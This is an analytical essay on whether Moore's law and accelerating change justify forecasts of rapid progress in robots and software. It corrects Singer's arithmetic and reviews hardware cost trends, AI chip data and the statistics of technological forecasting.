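# Moore's law and accelerating change as reasons to expect rapid progress in robots and software

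## The argument from Moore's law to better robots and software

Many forecasts of rapid progress in robots and software begin with computer hardware. For decades the computing power of a chip has doubled every year or two. Forecasters expect this doubling to continue and to make robots and software more capable, so they conclude that the systems people admire today will soon look primitive.

Peter W. Singer, an American political scientist then at the Brookings Institution, put the argument plainly in 2009, writing about war. US forces invaded Iraq in 2003 with no robots on the ground and had about 12,000 there by the end of 2008. *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer, 2009) describes two of the machines in use. The Predator, a 27-foot unmanned plane, can stay up for about 24 hours and fire missiles while its crew sits at a base in the United States. The PackBot, made by iRobot, weighs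 42 pounds and is about the size of a lawn mower. Soldiers drove it up to roadside bombs by remote control and used its gripper to take them apart.

Singer regarded both as early models. In *A Defense Force of Terminators is Almost Here* (2009), an article on Australia's military plans for 2030, he called them the Wright brothers' Flyer and the Model T Ford compared with what engineers already had in prototype. His reason was Moore's law, which he described in his talk *Wired for War* (2009). He said that the computing power of a microchip doubles every two years, so within 25 years robots would have computers a billion times as powerful. He meant the number literally, and later that year he asked Air Force officers and supporters to multiply the power of a Predator by a 1 with nine zeros behind it, as Bryant Jordan reported in *Predators?*.

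### Moore's law and steady doubling

A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, holds many of them on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling about every year. Gordon Moore was then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which is what Moore's law now usually means. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the forecast became a self-fulfilling prophecy because the industry made its engineers responsible for keeping up with it. The law describes the number of transistors, but Singer, like many others, stated it as a doubling of computing power, which is related but different. Popular accounts often give the period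 as 18 months.

This kind of growth is exponential, meaning that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, whereas linear growth adds the same amount. In a book excerpt in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-author Andrew McAfee retell an old story that shows the difference. The inventor of chess asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. After 32 squares the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, the crop of one large field. After all 64 he owes more than 18 quintillion, a pile bigger than Mount Everest.

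The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is how long it takes to double. A quantity that starts at N₀ and has doubling time T grows to N₀ × 2^(t/T) after a time t. The same formula can be used to find the doubling time from the starting amount, the final amount and the time between them. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip in 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000. That is an 18,000-fold increase, or slightly more than 14 doublings in 29 years, so the number of transistors doubled about every two years and grew about 40 percent a year.

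Graphs of such growth usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from a million to ten million. Steady exponential growth, which curves upward on an ordinary graph, becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A typical example is the chart of processor speed from the 1940s to 2030 in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005), the Pentagon's 25-year plan for drones. Its axis runs from one instruction per second to a billion billion. On an ordinary scale 20 centimetres tall, every machine slower than a million billion instructions per second would lie in the bottom fifth of a millimetre. The logarithmic scale makes all of them visible, but it also makes large errors look small. On a chart of the same height, a forecast that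 is ten times too high sits only about a centimetre above the line.

Moore made his forecast by extrapolation, which means carrying a past trend forward to predict later values. He drew a line through five points, for the years 1959 to 1964, and extended it to 65,000 components in 1975. He thought the rate would stay nearly constant for at least ten years and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain". The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in those ten years, which is close to his forecast. Other extrapolations fail quickly. By Singer's figures, the number of ground robots in Iraq rose sixteenfold in a year, from 150 at the end of 2004 to 2,400 at the end of 2005. Three more years at that rate would have put nearly ten million robots in Iraq by the end of 2008.

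### Singer's arithmetic

Singer's prediction of a billionfold increase in computing power by 2034 does not follow from his premise that it doubles every two years. At that rate, computing power would double 12.5 times in 25 years, an increase of about 5,800 times. A billionfold increase requires about 30 doublings, which would take 60 years and move the date to about 2069. To reach it in 25 years, computing power would have to double every ten months.

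| Doubling time | Doublings in 25 years | Growth over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 30 | about 1 billion |
| 12 months | 25 | about 34 million |
| 18 months | 16.7 | about 100,000 |
| 24 months | 12.5 | about 5,800 |

Even Moore's original 1965 rate, a doubling every year, falls short of the billionfold increase by a factor of 30. The article on Australia predicts that increase by 2030, only 21 years ahead, which widens the gap. Doubling every two years would yield a factor of only about 1,450 by then.

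Singer also addressed doubts that the trend would last. In TechRadar's *'When are the metal ones coming for me?'*, he said that even if progress went only one percent as fast as before, robots would still have computers a million times more powerful. But one percent of 30 doublings is 0.3 of a doubling, which would multiply computing power by about 1.2. With the correct figure of 12.5 doublings, the gain over the whole 25 years would be 9 percent.

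Singer returned to the point in 2012, in Brookings' *The Robotics Revolution*, but cautioned that "Moore's Law is not a law of physics" and does not have to hold. This time he imagined a pace "1/1000th slower" and again arrived at a million. A million is a thousandth of a billion, so his error seems to be that he divided the final result by a thousand instead of slowing the rate of growth. A millionfold gain in 25 years requires a doubling every 15 months, which makes his pessimistic case faster than Moore's law.

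The first mistake does limited harm. Computers 5,800 times as powerful would still be very different machines, and a reader could accept the corrected number and keep most of the conclusion. The second mistake is worse, because the conclusion depends heavily on the trend continuing, and the fallback was meant to show that it hardly does. Growth is exponential, so a modest slowdown that lasts for decades removes most of the gain.

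### The steps of the argument

With the numbers corrected, the argument still has to get from chips to robots. Written out in full, it has six steps.

1. Computer hardware has improved exponentially. This is a claim about the past, and measurements can settle it. But the thing that doubled must also be the thing that matters later on. Someone building a cheap robot cares less about the number of transistors on a chip than about price-performance, meaning how much calculation a fixed sum of money buys.

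2. The improvement will continue, at a similar rate, for as long as the forecast runs. Engineers must keep finding ways to better their chips, and companies must keep finding it worthwhile to pay them. The reviewer in Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) pointed out that no exponential trend can go on indefinitely, and that on the trend of the day transistors would be smaller than atoms within 15 years or so. People have also announced the end too early. According to WikiChip, Moore himself expected in 1975 that the trend would reach its limits around 1985.

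3. More compute, meaning more calculation in the training or running of a program, makes software more capable. For this to hold, a shortage of compute must be what keeps programs from doing better, and programmers must have methods that turn extra compute into better results. A payroll program on a chip a thousand times faster works out the same wages.

4. Progress feeds on itself, as better computers and programs help people to build the next ones. That help speeds things up only if it outweighs the growing difficulty of each further improvement. The argument can do without this step, since a steady doubling is fast enough. What the step adds is a doubling time that gets shorter.

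5. The gains carry over to robots. Here computing has to be the main thing that robots lack, rather than, say, better batteries or hands. A processor a billion times faster would leave the Predator with the same wings, engine and fuel tank, so multiplying "the power of that Predator" by a billion has no clear meaning.

6. Present systems will therefore soon be outdated. A better prototype is not enough for this. Some company has to make the successor at a price that buyers will pay, and the owners of the old machines have to decide to switch. A system can be inferior to the best available for years before anybody retires it.

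The conclusion about robots requires every step except the fourth. A forecaster who gives each of those five steps a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion a chance of about 59 percent. Singer mainly discusses the first two steps and the Model T. In the article on Australia, he goes straight from faster chips to robots "with far different capabilities" and omits the third step, on which so much of the argument depends.

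### Versions in defense planning, economics and AI forecasting

Singer was writing for defense planners and asked little of them. The Australian government had published a plan for its forces in 2030 that included little about unmanned systems beyond the purchase of seven high-altitude drones. Singer compared this to planning in 1909 for the wars of 1930 and discussing only horse cavalry. To accept his advice, a planner need only believe that the drones of 2030 will be much better than those of 2009, and a 1,450-fold improvement in computing supports that belief as well as a billion-fold one.

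Pentagon planners were already forecasting this way, and based their drone roadmap for 2000 to 2025 on what they called "Moore's Law-style trends". In the 2005 edition, planners at the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated human thinking speed at 100 trillion instructions per second. They expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2015 and a processor that fast to cost about $10,000 by 2030. A summary in *Unmanned Future Plotted* (2005) adds the forecast that a computer with human-equivalent speed and memory would become small enough to fly on a drone between 2025 and 2030. The planners were more careful about the third step than Singer. They wrote that processors with human-like speed and memory were necessary to replace a pilot, but not that they would be sufficient. They also advised the Pentagon to leave processors to the commercial market and spend its research money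 on algorithms and radiation-tolerant circuits. Yet they expected a robot plane to receive its fighter training in a download lasting seconds, which assumes somebody has already turned a fighter pilot's skill into software.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, both at MIT, made the economic case in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). In an extract published by Nextgov as *The Dawn of the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they call self-driving cars, useful humanoid robots and a quiz-winning computer "the warm-up acts". Self-driving cars are their best evidence. strategy+business' *Moore's Law is still changing everything* recounts that in 2004, when the US military's research agency DARPA held a 150-mile desert race for driverless vehicles, the best entrant managed 7.4 miles. That year the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane cited driving in traffic as an example of work that computers could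 not easily take over. In October 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads with no human involvement, and more than 140,000 with only minor help.

To explain the surprise, Brynjolfsson and McAfee went back to the chessboard. They started the count in 1958, when the US government began to record business investment in information technology, and allowed 18 months per square. McAfee showed the sum on a slide in his lecture *The Second Machine Age*: 1958 + 32 × 1.5 = 2006. They argued that computing had then entered the second half of the board, where the numbers become astonishing. They offered this as a rough estimate, and it depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. With two-year doublings, the halfway point moves to 2022. The halfway point is also not special, because on every square after the first, the new grains outnumber all the earlier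 grains together by one. An observer at any date can therefore say that most of the growth has only just happened.

Their case has firmer support than the chessboard story. In the excerpt that WBUR published, they cite the computer scientist Martin Grötschel, who found that computers solved a standard optimization problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. They also credit Google's success with driverless cars to detailed map data and good sensors as well as to processing power. This evidence makes rapid progress in software more believable, but it makes Moore's law a smaller part of the reason to expect it.

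In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil relies most on the fourth step. He claims that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially, and that this holds for technology in general, not only for chips. If he is right, computing power could keep growing after transistors stop shrinking, because another technology can take over. The doubling time would also keep getting shorter. Starting from a doubling every two years, growth could reach Singer's billionfold increase in 25 years only if the doubling time shortened in this way, though Singer himself assumed a fixed two years.

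## How fast computer hardware has improved

Computing power doubles every year, every two years or more slowly, depending on what one counts. People use the name Moore's law for growth in at least five quantities: the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of one processor, calculations per dollar, calculations per joule of electrical energy, and the total compute in use. These have grown at different rates. A quantity that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold in a decade, while one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold and one that doubles every three years grows only about tenfold.

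### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it held, so Moore reasoned that each component became cheaper as engineers added more. Past a certain number, manufacturing flaws ruined so many chips that the cost per component rose again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

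In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) examined the sources of a roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines fit about 32 times as many components into the same space. Together these account for a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", including designs that used less of the surface for insulation and wiring.

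In 1965 Moore had simply extrapolated the existing trend, but in 1975 he predicted that growth would slow because designers had little unused chip surface left to reclaim. He thought they could gain at most another factor of four this way, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. By his own figures, larger chips and finer lines alone had doubled the number of components per chip about every 21 months, which implies slightly faster growth than he predicted.

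### Dennard scaling and clock speed

For about thirty years, making transistors smaller also made them faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers call this relationship Dennard scaling. For example, engineers might shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage by the same factor.

1. The transistor now covers 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of the old area, so twice as many fit on a chip.
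2. Its capacitance, which is the charge it needs per volt in order to switch, falls to 0.7.
3. It switches in 0.7 of the time. The chip's clock, which sets the pace of the processor's steps, can therefore run about 1.4 times as fast.
4. The power it uses for switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is the capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. That comes to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half.

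Each new generation of chips halved the area and power of a transistor, so the heat per square millimetre stayed the same. Designers could fit twice as many transistors in the same space and run them 1.4 times as fast without better cooling.

This depended on lowering the voltage each time, which stopped working in the mid-2000s. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. To run it at a lower voltage, engineers must also lower the threshold at which it turns on, and every tenth of a volt off the threshold multiplies the leakage roughly tenfold. Eventually the leakage wasted so much power that they could not lower the voltage much further. With V fixed, the calculation in step 4 becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many in the same space gives off twice the heat. Designers avoided most of this increase by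 keeping the clock speed the same.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, date the end of Dennard scaling to about 2004. Clock speeds rose steeply until then. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives median clock speeds of 8 million cycles a second for computers of the 1980s, 182 million for the 1990s and 1.8 billion for 2000 to 2006. Desktop processors today still run at a few billion cycles a second.

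Transistor counts kept rising, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Cores can split a job whose parts are independent, but they cannot speed up a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. Using standard tests that time real programs, Coyle and Hampton found that the speed at which processors finish a single task grew more slowly after 2005, while the number of tasks they could finish in a given time kept growing at the old rate until about 2015.

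Engineers designed graphics processors, or GPUs, to draw video images using thousands of simple processing units that work in parallel. Training a neural network breaks down into many independent multiplications, so AI could use parallel computing power, which was still growing. Programs that have to work step by step have gained much less from new hardware since the mid-2000s.

### The cost of a calculation since 1850

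Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He measured speed relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. He then divided the cost of owning and running each machine by its speed.

On this measure, a calculation became about seven trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006. Most of the fall in cost came after a sharp break in the trend around 1944. In 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs claimed that a clerk with its adding machine worked six times as fast as one without. Until the Second World War, even the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with pencil and paper. The tasks in the comparison change over the period, from adding columns of figures to running whole programs. Nordhaus thinks this makes his series understate the fall, because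 no amount of money could have bought some of today's calculations a century ago.

Coyle and Hampton extended the work to 2022, using the prices of chips instead of those of whole computers. Both papers give logarithmic rates of decline, but Nordhaus uses natural logarithms and Coyle and Hampton use base 10, so their percentages are not comparable. A decline of "20 percent a year" means a doubling time of three and a half years in Nordhaus's paper and one and a half years in Coyle and Hampton's. Both sets of results are given below as doubling times.

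| Period | Hardware | Doubling time of calculations per dollar | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | computers | 1.5 years | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | computers | 1.6 years | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | computers | 1.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | computers | 3.2 years | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | computers | 0.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | computers | 1.1 years | Nordhaus |
| 2000–2005 | ordinary processors | 1.5 years | Coyle and Hampton |
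| 2005–2015 | ordinary processors | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | ordinary processors | 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 2.1 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |

The figure of 21 years overstates the slowdown. It averages four tests, and computing became more expensive after 2015 on one of them, which measures single tasks in arithmetic with decimals. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and pandemic chip shortages may have pushed prices up. Without that test, the doubling time is about eight years, which is still very slow by earlier standards.

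Calculations were already getting cheaper rapidly twenty years before Moore's article, on machines built from vacuum tubes and then single transistors. This supports Kurzweil's claim that the trend can continue after any one technology stops improving. GPUs are a more recent example, since they kept improving after ordinary processors had nearly stopped. How much they make up for the slowdown depends on what programs people run. Coyle and Hampton had no figures for GPUs' share of the world's computing, so they tried several assumptions. If GPUs had reached 5 percent of the total by 2022, calculations per dollar across all chips doubled about every 16 years after 2015. If GPUs had reached half, the doubling time was 3.6 years.

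The doubling every two years that Singer assumed in 2009 was therefore already too fast for the price of ordinary computing, though about right for GPUs.

### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher then working for the European Commission, argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that Moore's law had never been valid. He first criticized the popular version, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months. Moore denied ever saying this and traced the figure to a colleague at Intel who had combined the two-year doubling of transistors with the rise in clock speeds. The 18-month version greatly overestimates transistor counts. Starting from the first microprocessor of 1971, it predicts about 1.4 billion more transistors than Intel's Pentium 4 had in 2000, while doubling every two years overshoots by only about 10 million.

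Even the two-year doubling time is an average of widely varying rates. Tuomi plotted nearly all of Intel's processors and found that the number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 came out in the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the early Pentium families. The count then rose sharply, mostly because Intel began to put memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. In June 1998 its 300-megahertz Celeron had 7.5 million transistors. A few months later, a new version running at the same speed had 19 million because Intel had added memory.

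He also doubted the evidence that the doubling was annual at first. The latest chip on Moore's 1975 chart was a memory device that held 16,384 bits, but Moore counted it as having about 64,000 components. Intel withdrew the chip after a few months, so it was probably not the most economical one of its day.

Tuomi miscalculates how quickly computer prices halved. He cites estimates that desktop computers of constant quality became 18 percent cheaper each year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent cheaper in the early 1990s and 41 percent cheaper in the late 1990s. From these he derives halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months, all longer than the 18 months in the rule he set out to refute. But those are the times in which something growing at those rates would double. The correct halving times are about 42, 20 and 16 months, so by the late 1990s these prices were falling faster than the rule predicts.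 He is right that estimates disagree. Another study he cites put the fall in the late 1990s at only 17 percent a year, which means halving in almost four years.

Kurzweil replied in 2003 that the growth was nevertheless exponential. He argued that transistors per chip were only one measure, and that the one to follow was how much computing a dollar buys, across every technology people have used for computing.

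The table above supports Kurzweil's claim that the improvement was large and Tuomi's that it was irregular. Calculations per dollar grew enormously for sixty years, through several changes of technology. But they grew about ninefold between 1975 and 1985 and about 1,700-fold in the next ten years, and Nordhaus could not explain the slow period. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the previous decade's trend would have underestimated the 1995 figure by a factor of nearly 200. For ordinary processors, the doubling time lengthened again after 2005, whereas Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns suggests it should have kept shrinking.

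### Chip progress by 2026

Almost all AI chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan, TSMC, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps public data on AI hardware. TSMC's latest process, called 2 nanometres, went into volume production in late 2025. TSMC advertises that it fits about 15 percent more transistors into a given area than the previous one. If every two-year generation brought a gain of that size, density would take about ten years to double. Each transistor gets cheaper only if the price of a wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut, rises by less than about 15 percent, and TSMC does not publish its prices.

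Designers have kept transistor counts rising anyway by using more silicon. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Its 2024 Blackwell chip has 208 billion, on two pieces of silicon in one package. Counts have still doubled about every two years since 1971, when a chip had 2,300 transistors, which is almost exactly Moore's revised rate. But the second piece of silicon adds cost, so the transistor count now overstates how much manufacturing has improved.

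The speed of a single AI chip, measured in operations on 16-bit numbers, has grown by 36 percent a year, according to Rahman in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Some of the gain in AI chips has come from using shorter numbers, which let a circuit do more operations in the same time. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision. Epoch AI put the growth in raw operations per second at only about 20 percent a year, with shorter numbers and circuits specialized for AI supplying further gains. Like the cleverness that Moore saw running out in 1975, shorter numbers are a limited source of gains, because designers have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and in some cases 4, and can halve the length only a few more times.

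Energy efficiency has improved more than the end of Dennard scaling might suggest. Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the number of calculations leading AI chips perform per joule doubles about every two years. For a battery-powered robot, energy efficiency can matter more than price.

Epoch AI measured calculations per dollar by dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025 the result rose by about 49 percent a year after inflation, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. The plausible range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, because the data cover only twelve quarters and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale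 in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful. A dollar therefore buys 37 times as much computing, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

This is much faster than the 3.7 years that Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs between 2015 and 2022, but the two figures measure different things. Coyle and Hampton counted operations on 32-bit numbers and included chips for ordinary graphics. Epoch AI counted chips built for AI, each in the number format in which it performs best, and adjusted for the length of the numbers. Hardware has improved rapidly for running neural networks but little for running ordinary programs.

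Total AI compute has grown even faster. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold.

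| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2024 | 2 years | 32-fold |
| Speed of one AI chip | 2.3 years | about 20-fold |
| Calculations per joule, AI chips | 2 years | about 30-fold |
| Calculations per dollar, AI chips, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | about 55-fold |
| AI compute sold per quarter, since 2024 | 9 months | about 10,000-fold |

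All these figures measure arithmetic at full speed, but in practice an AI chip often waits for data from its memory or other chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that accounts for these delays. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting operations therefore understates recent progress, at least for running agents.

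Memory prices have fallen less steadily. The price index that Tuomi cites fell by about 41 percent a year in the late 1970s but only 19 percent a year between 1986 and 1996. In late 2025 the price of DRAM, the working memory of computers, rose steeply as orders for AI data centers exceeded supply.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

Total compute can grow because chips improve or because people buy more of them, and Moore's law concerns only the first. According to Epoch AI's sales figures, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the compute sold per quarter rose about 40-fold. The increase in spending amounts to four doublings and the improvement in performance per dollar to one and a third, so spending accounts for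 about three quarters of the growth.

Most of the gap between growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar dates from 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. Spending rose almost sixfold in a year, while performance per dollar barely changed. From the first quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, the two contributed almost equally to growth in computing power, with spending rising 2.7-fold and performance per dollar 2.5-fold. But this period includes the whole jump to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it may overstate the typical contribution of better hardware.

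The performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost doubled every 13 months, according to Epoch AI, so about 70 percent of the growth came from spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power these machines need doubled every year, while performance per watt improved by only 34 percent a year. The largest of them in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had cost an estimated $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts.

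Buyers could also get more for their money without any technical progress, because much of the price of AI chips is profit. Epoch AI estimates that the parts and assembly of AI chips from four major designers cost about $53 billion in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion that year on a slightly wider range of chips. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its margins, buyers would get a one-time jump in calculations per dollar.

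Budgets cannot keep growing at this pace for long. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to build more. If spending on chips stopped rising and performance per dollar kept improving at its 2023 to 2025 rate, the compute sold each quarter would double every 20 months instead of every nine.

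## How far a past trend can be carried forward

Singer extended Moore's law 25 years ahead and gave a single number. A planner judging that number needs to know how far off it is likely to be. Past trends in other technologies can help estimate this error. Researchers have collected cost records for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and tested how well a simple extrapolation would have predicted each product's later costs.

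### Farmer and Lafond's model

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Every year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the inflation-adjusted cost. The drift μ is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shock n comes from a bell curve with standard deviation K, so a larger K means the cost changes more erratically. Without shocks, the cost would fall by the same percentage every year, which is Moore's law applied to prices.

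Many forecasters fit a straight line to the logarithms of past prices and expect the price to return to that line immediately after any departure. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) forecast the cost of solar electricity this way in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Expensive materials had recently pushed the cost above its trend, so their forecast begins with a sharp fall in a single year. In a random-walk model, shocks are permanent and the forecast starts from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found this model more accurate on average, especially for the next few years.

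To forecast τ years ahead, they add τ times the estimated drift to the latest value of y. Their estimate of the drift is the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last costs in the record. If the record contains m yearly changes, the expected squared error of the forecast is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate over the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, because a small mistake in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast. A longer record reduces the second term but not the first. The two terms are equal when the forecast runs as far ahead as the record runs back. In 1965 Moore forecast ten years ahead from about five years of data. The bracket is then 10 + 100/5 = 30, so two thirds of his expected squared error came from uncertainty about the drift.

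### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, dropping crude oil, corn and nuclear power, among others. They then used hindcasting, which means forecasting the past from still earlier data. For each year in a technology's record, they estimated the trend from the latest six years of costs and forecast every later year, up to 20 years ahead. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

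The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that persist, so that one year of unusually fast progress often leads to another. They added a parameter θ for the part of each shock that carries over into the next year. A value of 0.63 matched the errors at almost every horizon, but they chose that value to fit the errors. Direct estimates from the individual cost records average only about 0.25, so some of the extra error may have another cause, such as changes in the drift.

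Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used longer records, up to the 16 years they could test properly, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable and old data remained useful. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this. They tested only technologies that still showed a clear improvement at the end of the record. This favored the method, because a forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies those would be.

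### A worked example for transistors

Farmer and Lafond have 38 years of data on the price of a transistor, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. That drift multiplies the price by e^−0.50, or 0.61, every year, so the price halves about every 17 months.

1. The best estimate of the change in y is 10 × −0.50 = −5. The price falls by a factor of e^5, or about 148.
2. The record has 37 yearly changes, so the bracket in the error formula is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7.
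3. Persistent shocks multiply this by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), a shortcut from Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*. With θ at 0.63 the multiplier is 1.9, which raises the bracket to 24.2.
4. The standard error is K times the square root of 24.2, or 1.18.
5. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 2.31 on the logarithmic scale. That is a factor of about 10 in the price.

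| Years ahead | Best estimate of the fall in price | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | 2.6-fold to 57-fold |
| 10 | 148-fold | 15-fold to 1,500-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 600-fold to 810,000-fold |

Even the low end of the ten-year range is a large improvement, so a planner can rely on the trend to predict that transistors will become much cheaper, but not to predict their price to within a factor of two.

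Over Singer's 25 years, slightly further ahead than Farmer and Lafond tested, the same method gives a best estimate of a 270,000-fold fall in the price of a transistor, with a range from 4,000-fold to 18 million-fold. Singer's billionfold increase in computer power is far above this range, while the 5,800-fold increase that follows from doubling every two years is near the bottom. The comparison is loose because transistor price and computer power are different measures, but it shows that a 25-year forecast given as a single figure leaves out a great deal of uncertainty.

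Transistors have also been unusually predictable for a technology that improves so fast. Of the 53 technologies, the ones that improved faster generally had larger shocks. DRAM had a drift similar to that of transistors (−0.45) but larger shocks (K = 0.38). Its price is forecast to fall 90-fold over ten years, with a range from about 2-fold to 3,500-fold.

### Wright's law

Moore's law makes progress depend on the calendar, as if chips would improve however many people bought them. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that costs depend on experience. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles:

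cost = a × Q^ω

Here Q is cumulative production, a is a constant and ω is a negative number that differs between products. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate ω at −0.38, so each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^−0.38, or 0.77, a fall of 23 percent.

They compared the two laws on 51 technologies, almost the same set as before. Wright's law had an advantage because they gave it the true figures for later production, which no real forecaster would have. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly better. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

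Production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady logarithmic rate r, Wright's law makes the logarithm of cost fall by a steady amount each year. This yearly change, the drift μ, equals the Wright's law exponent ω times r. For transistors, ω is −0.849 and r is 0.582, which gives −0.494, very close to the measured drift of −0.498. Yearly production fluctuates, but adding up all past production smooths out the fluctuations, so the logarithm of the total rises almost steadily with time.

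Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) forecast in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs keep falling with time. They forecast $12 to $15 if costs instead fall with cumulative production, as in Wright's law, and installations grow at a plausible slower rate.

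The difference could be larger for AI chips, because their production has grown so quickly. At 2.5-fold growth a year, total output to date is only about 1.7 times the latest year's, and it doubles every nine months. If yearly output stopped growing, the next three doublings of the total would take about 1.7, 3.3 and 6.7 years. If spending on chips stopped growing, performance per dollar would therefore also improve more slowly under Wright's law, but not under Moore's law.

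Past data cannot easily settle whether costs fall with time, as in Moore's law, or with cumulative production, as in Wright's law. Lafond and colleagues note that nobody has established that production causes costs to fall. Falling prices also lead people to buy more, which would produce the same correlation. Combining the laws does not help either, because extra parameters mostly fit the noise when records are short. When Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies, one that included both time and cumulative production fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

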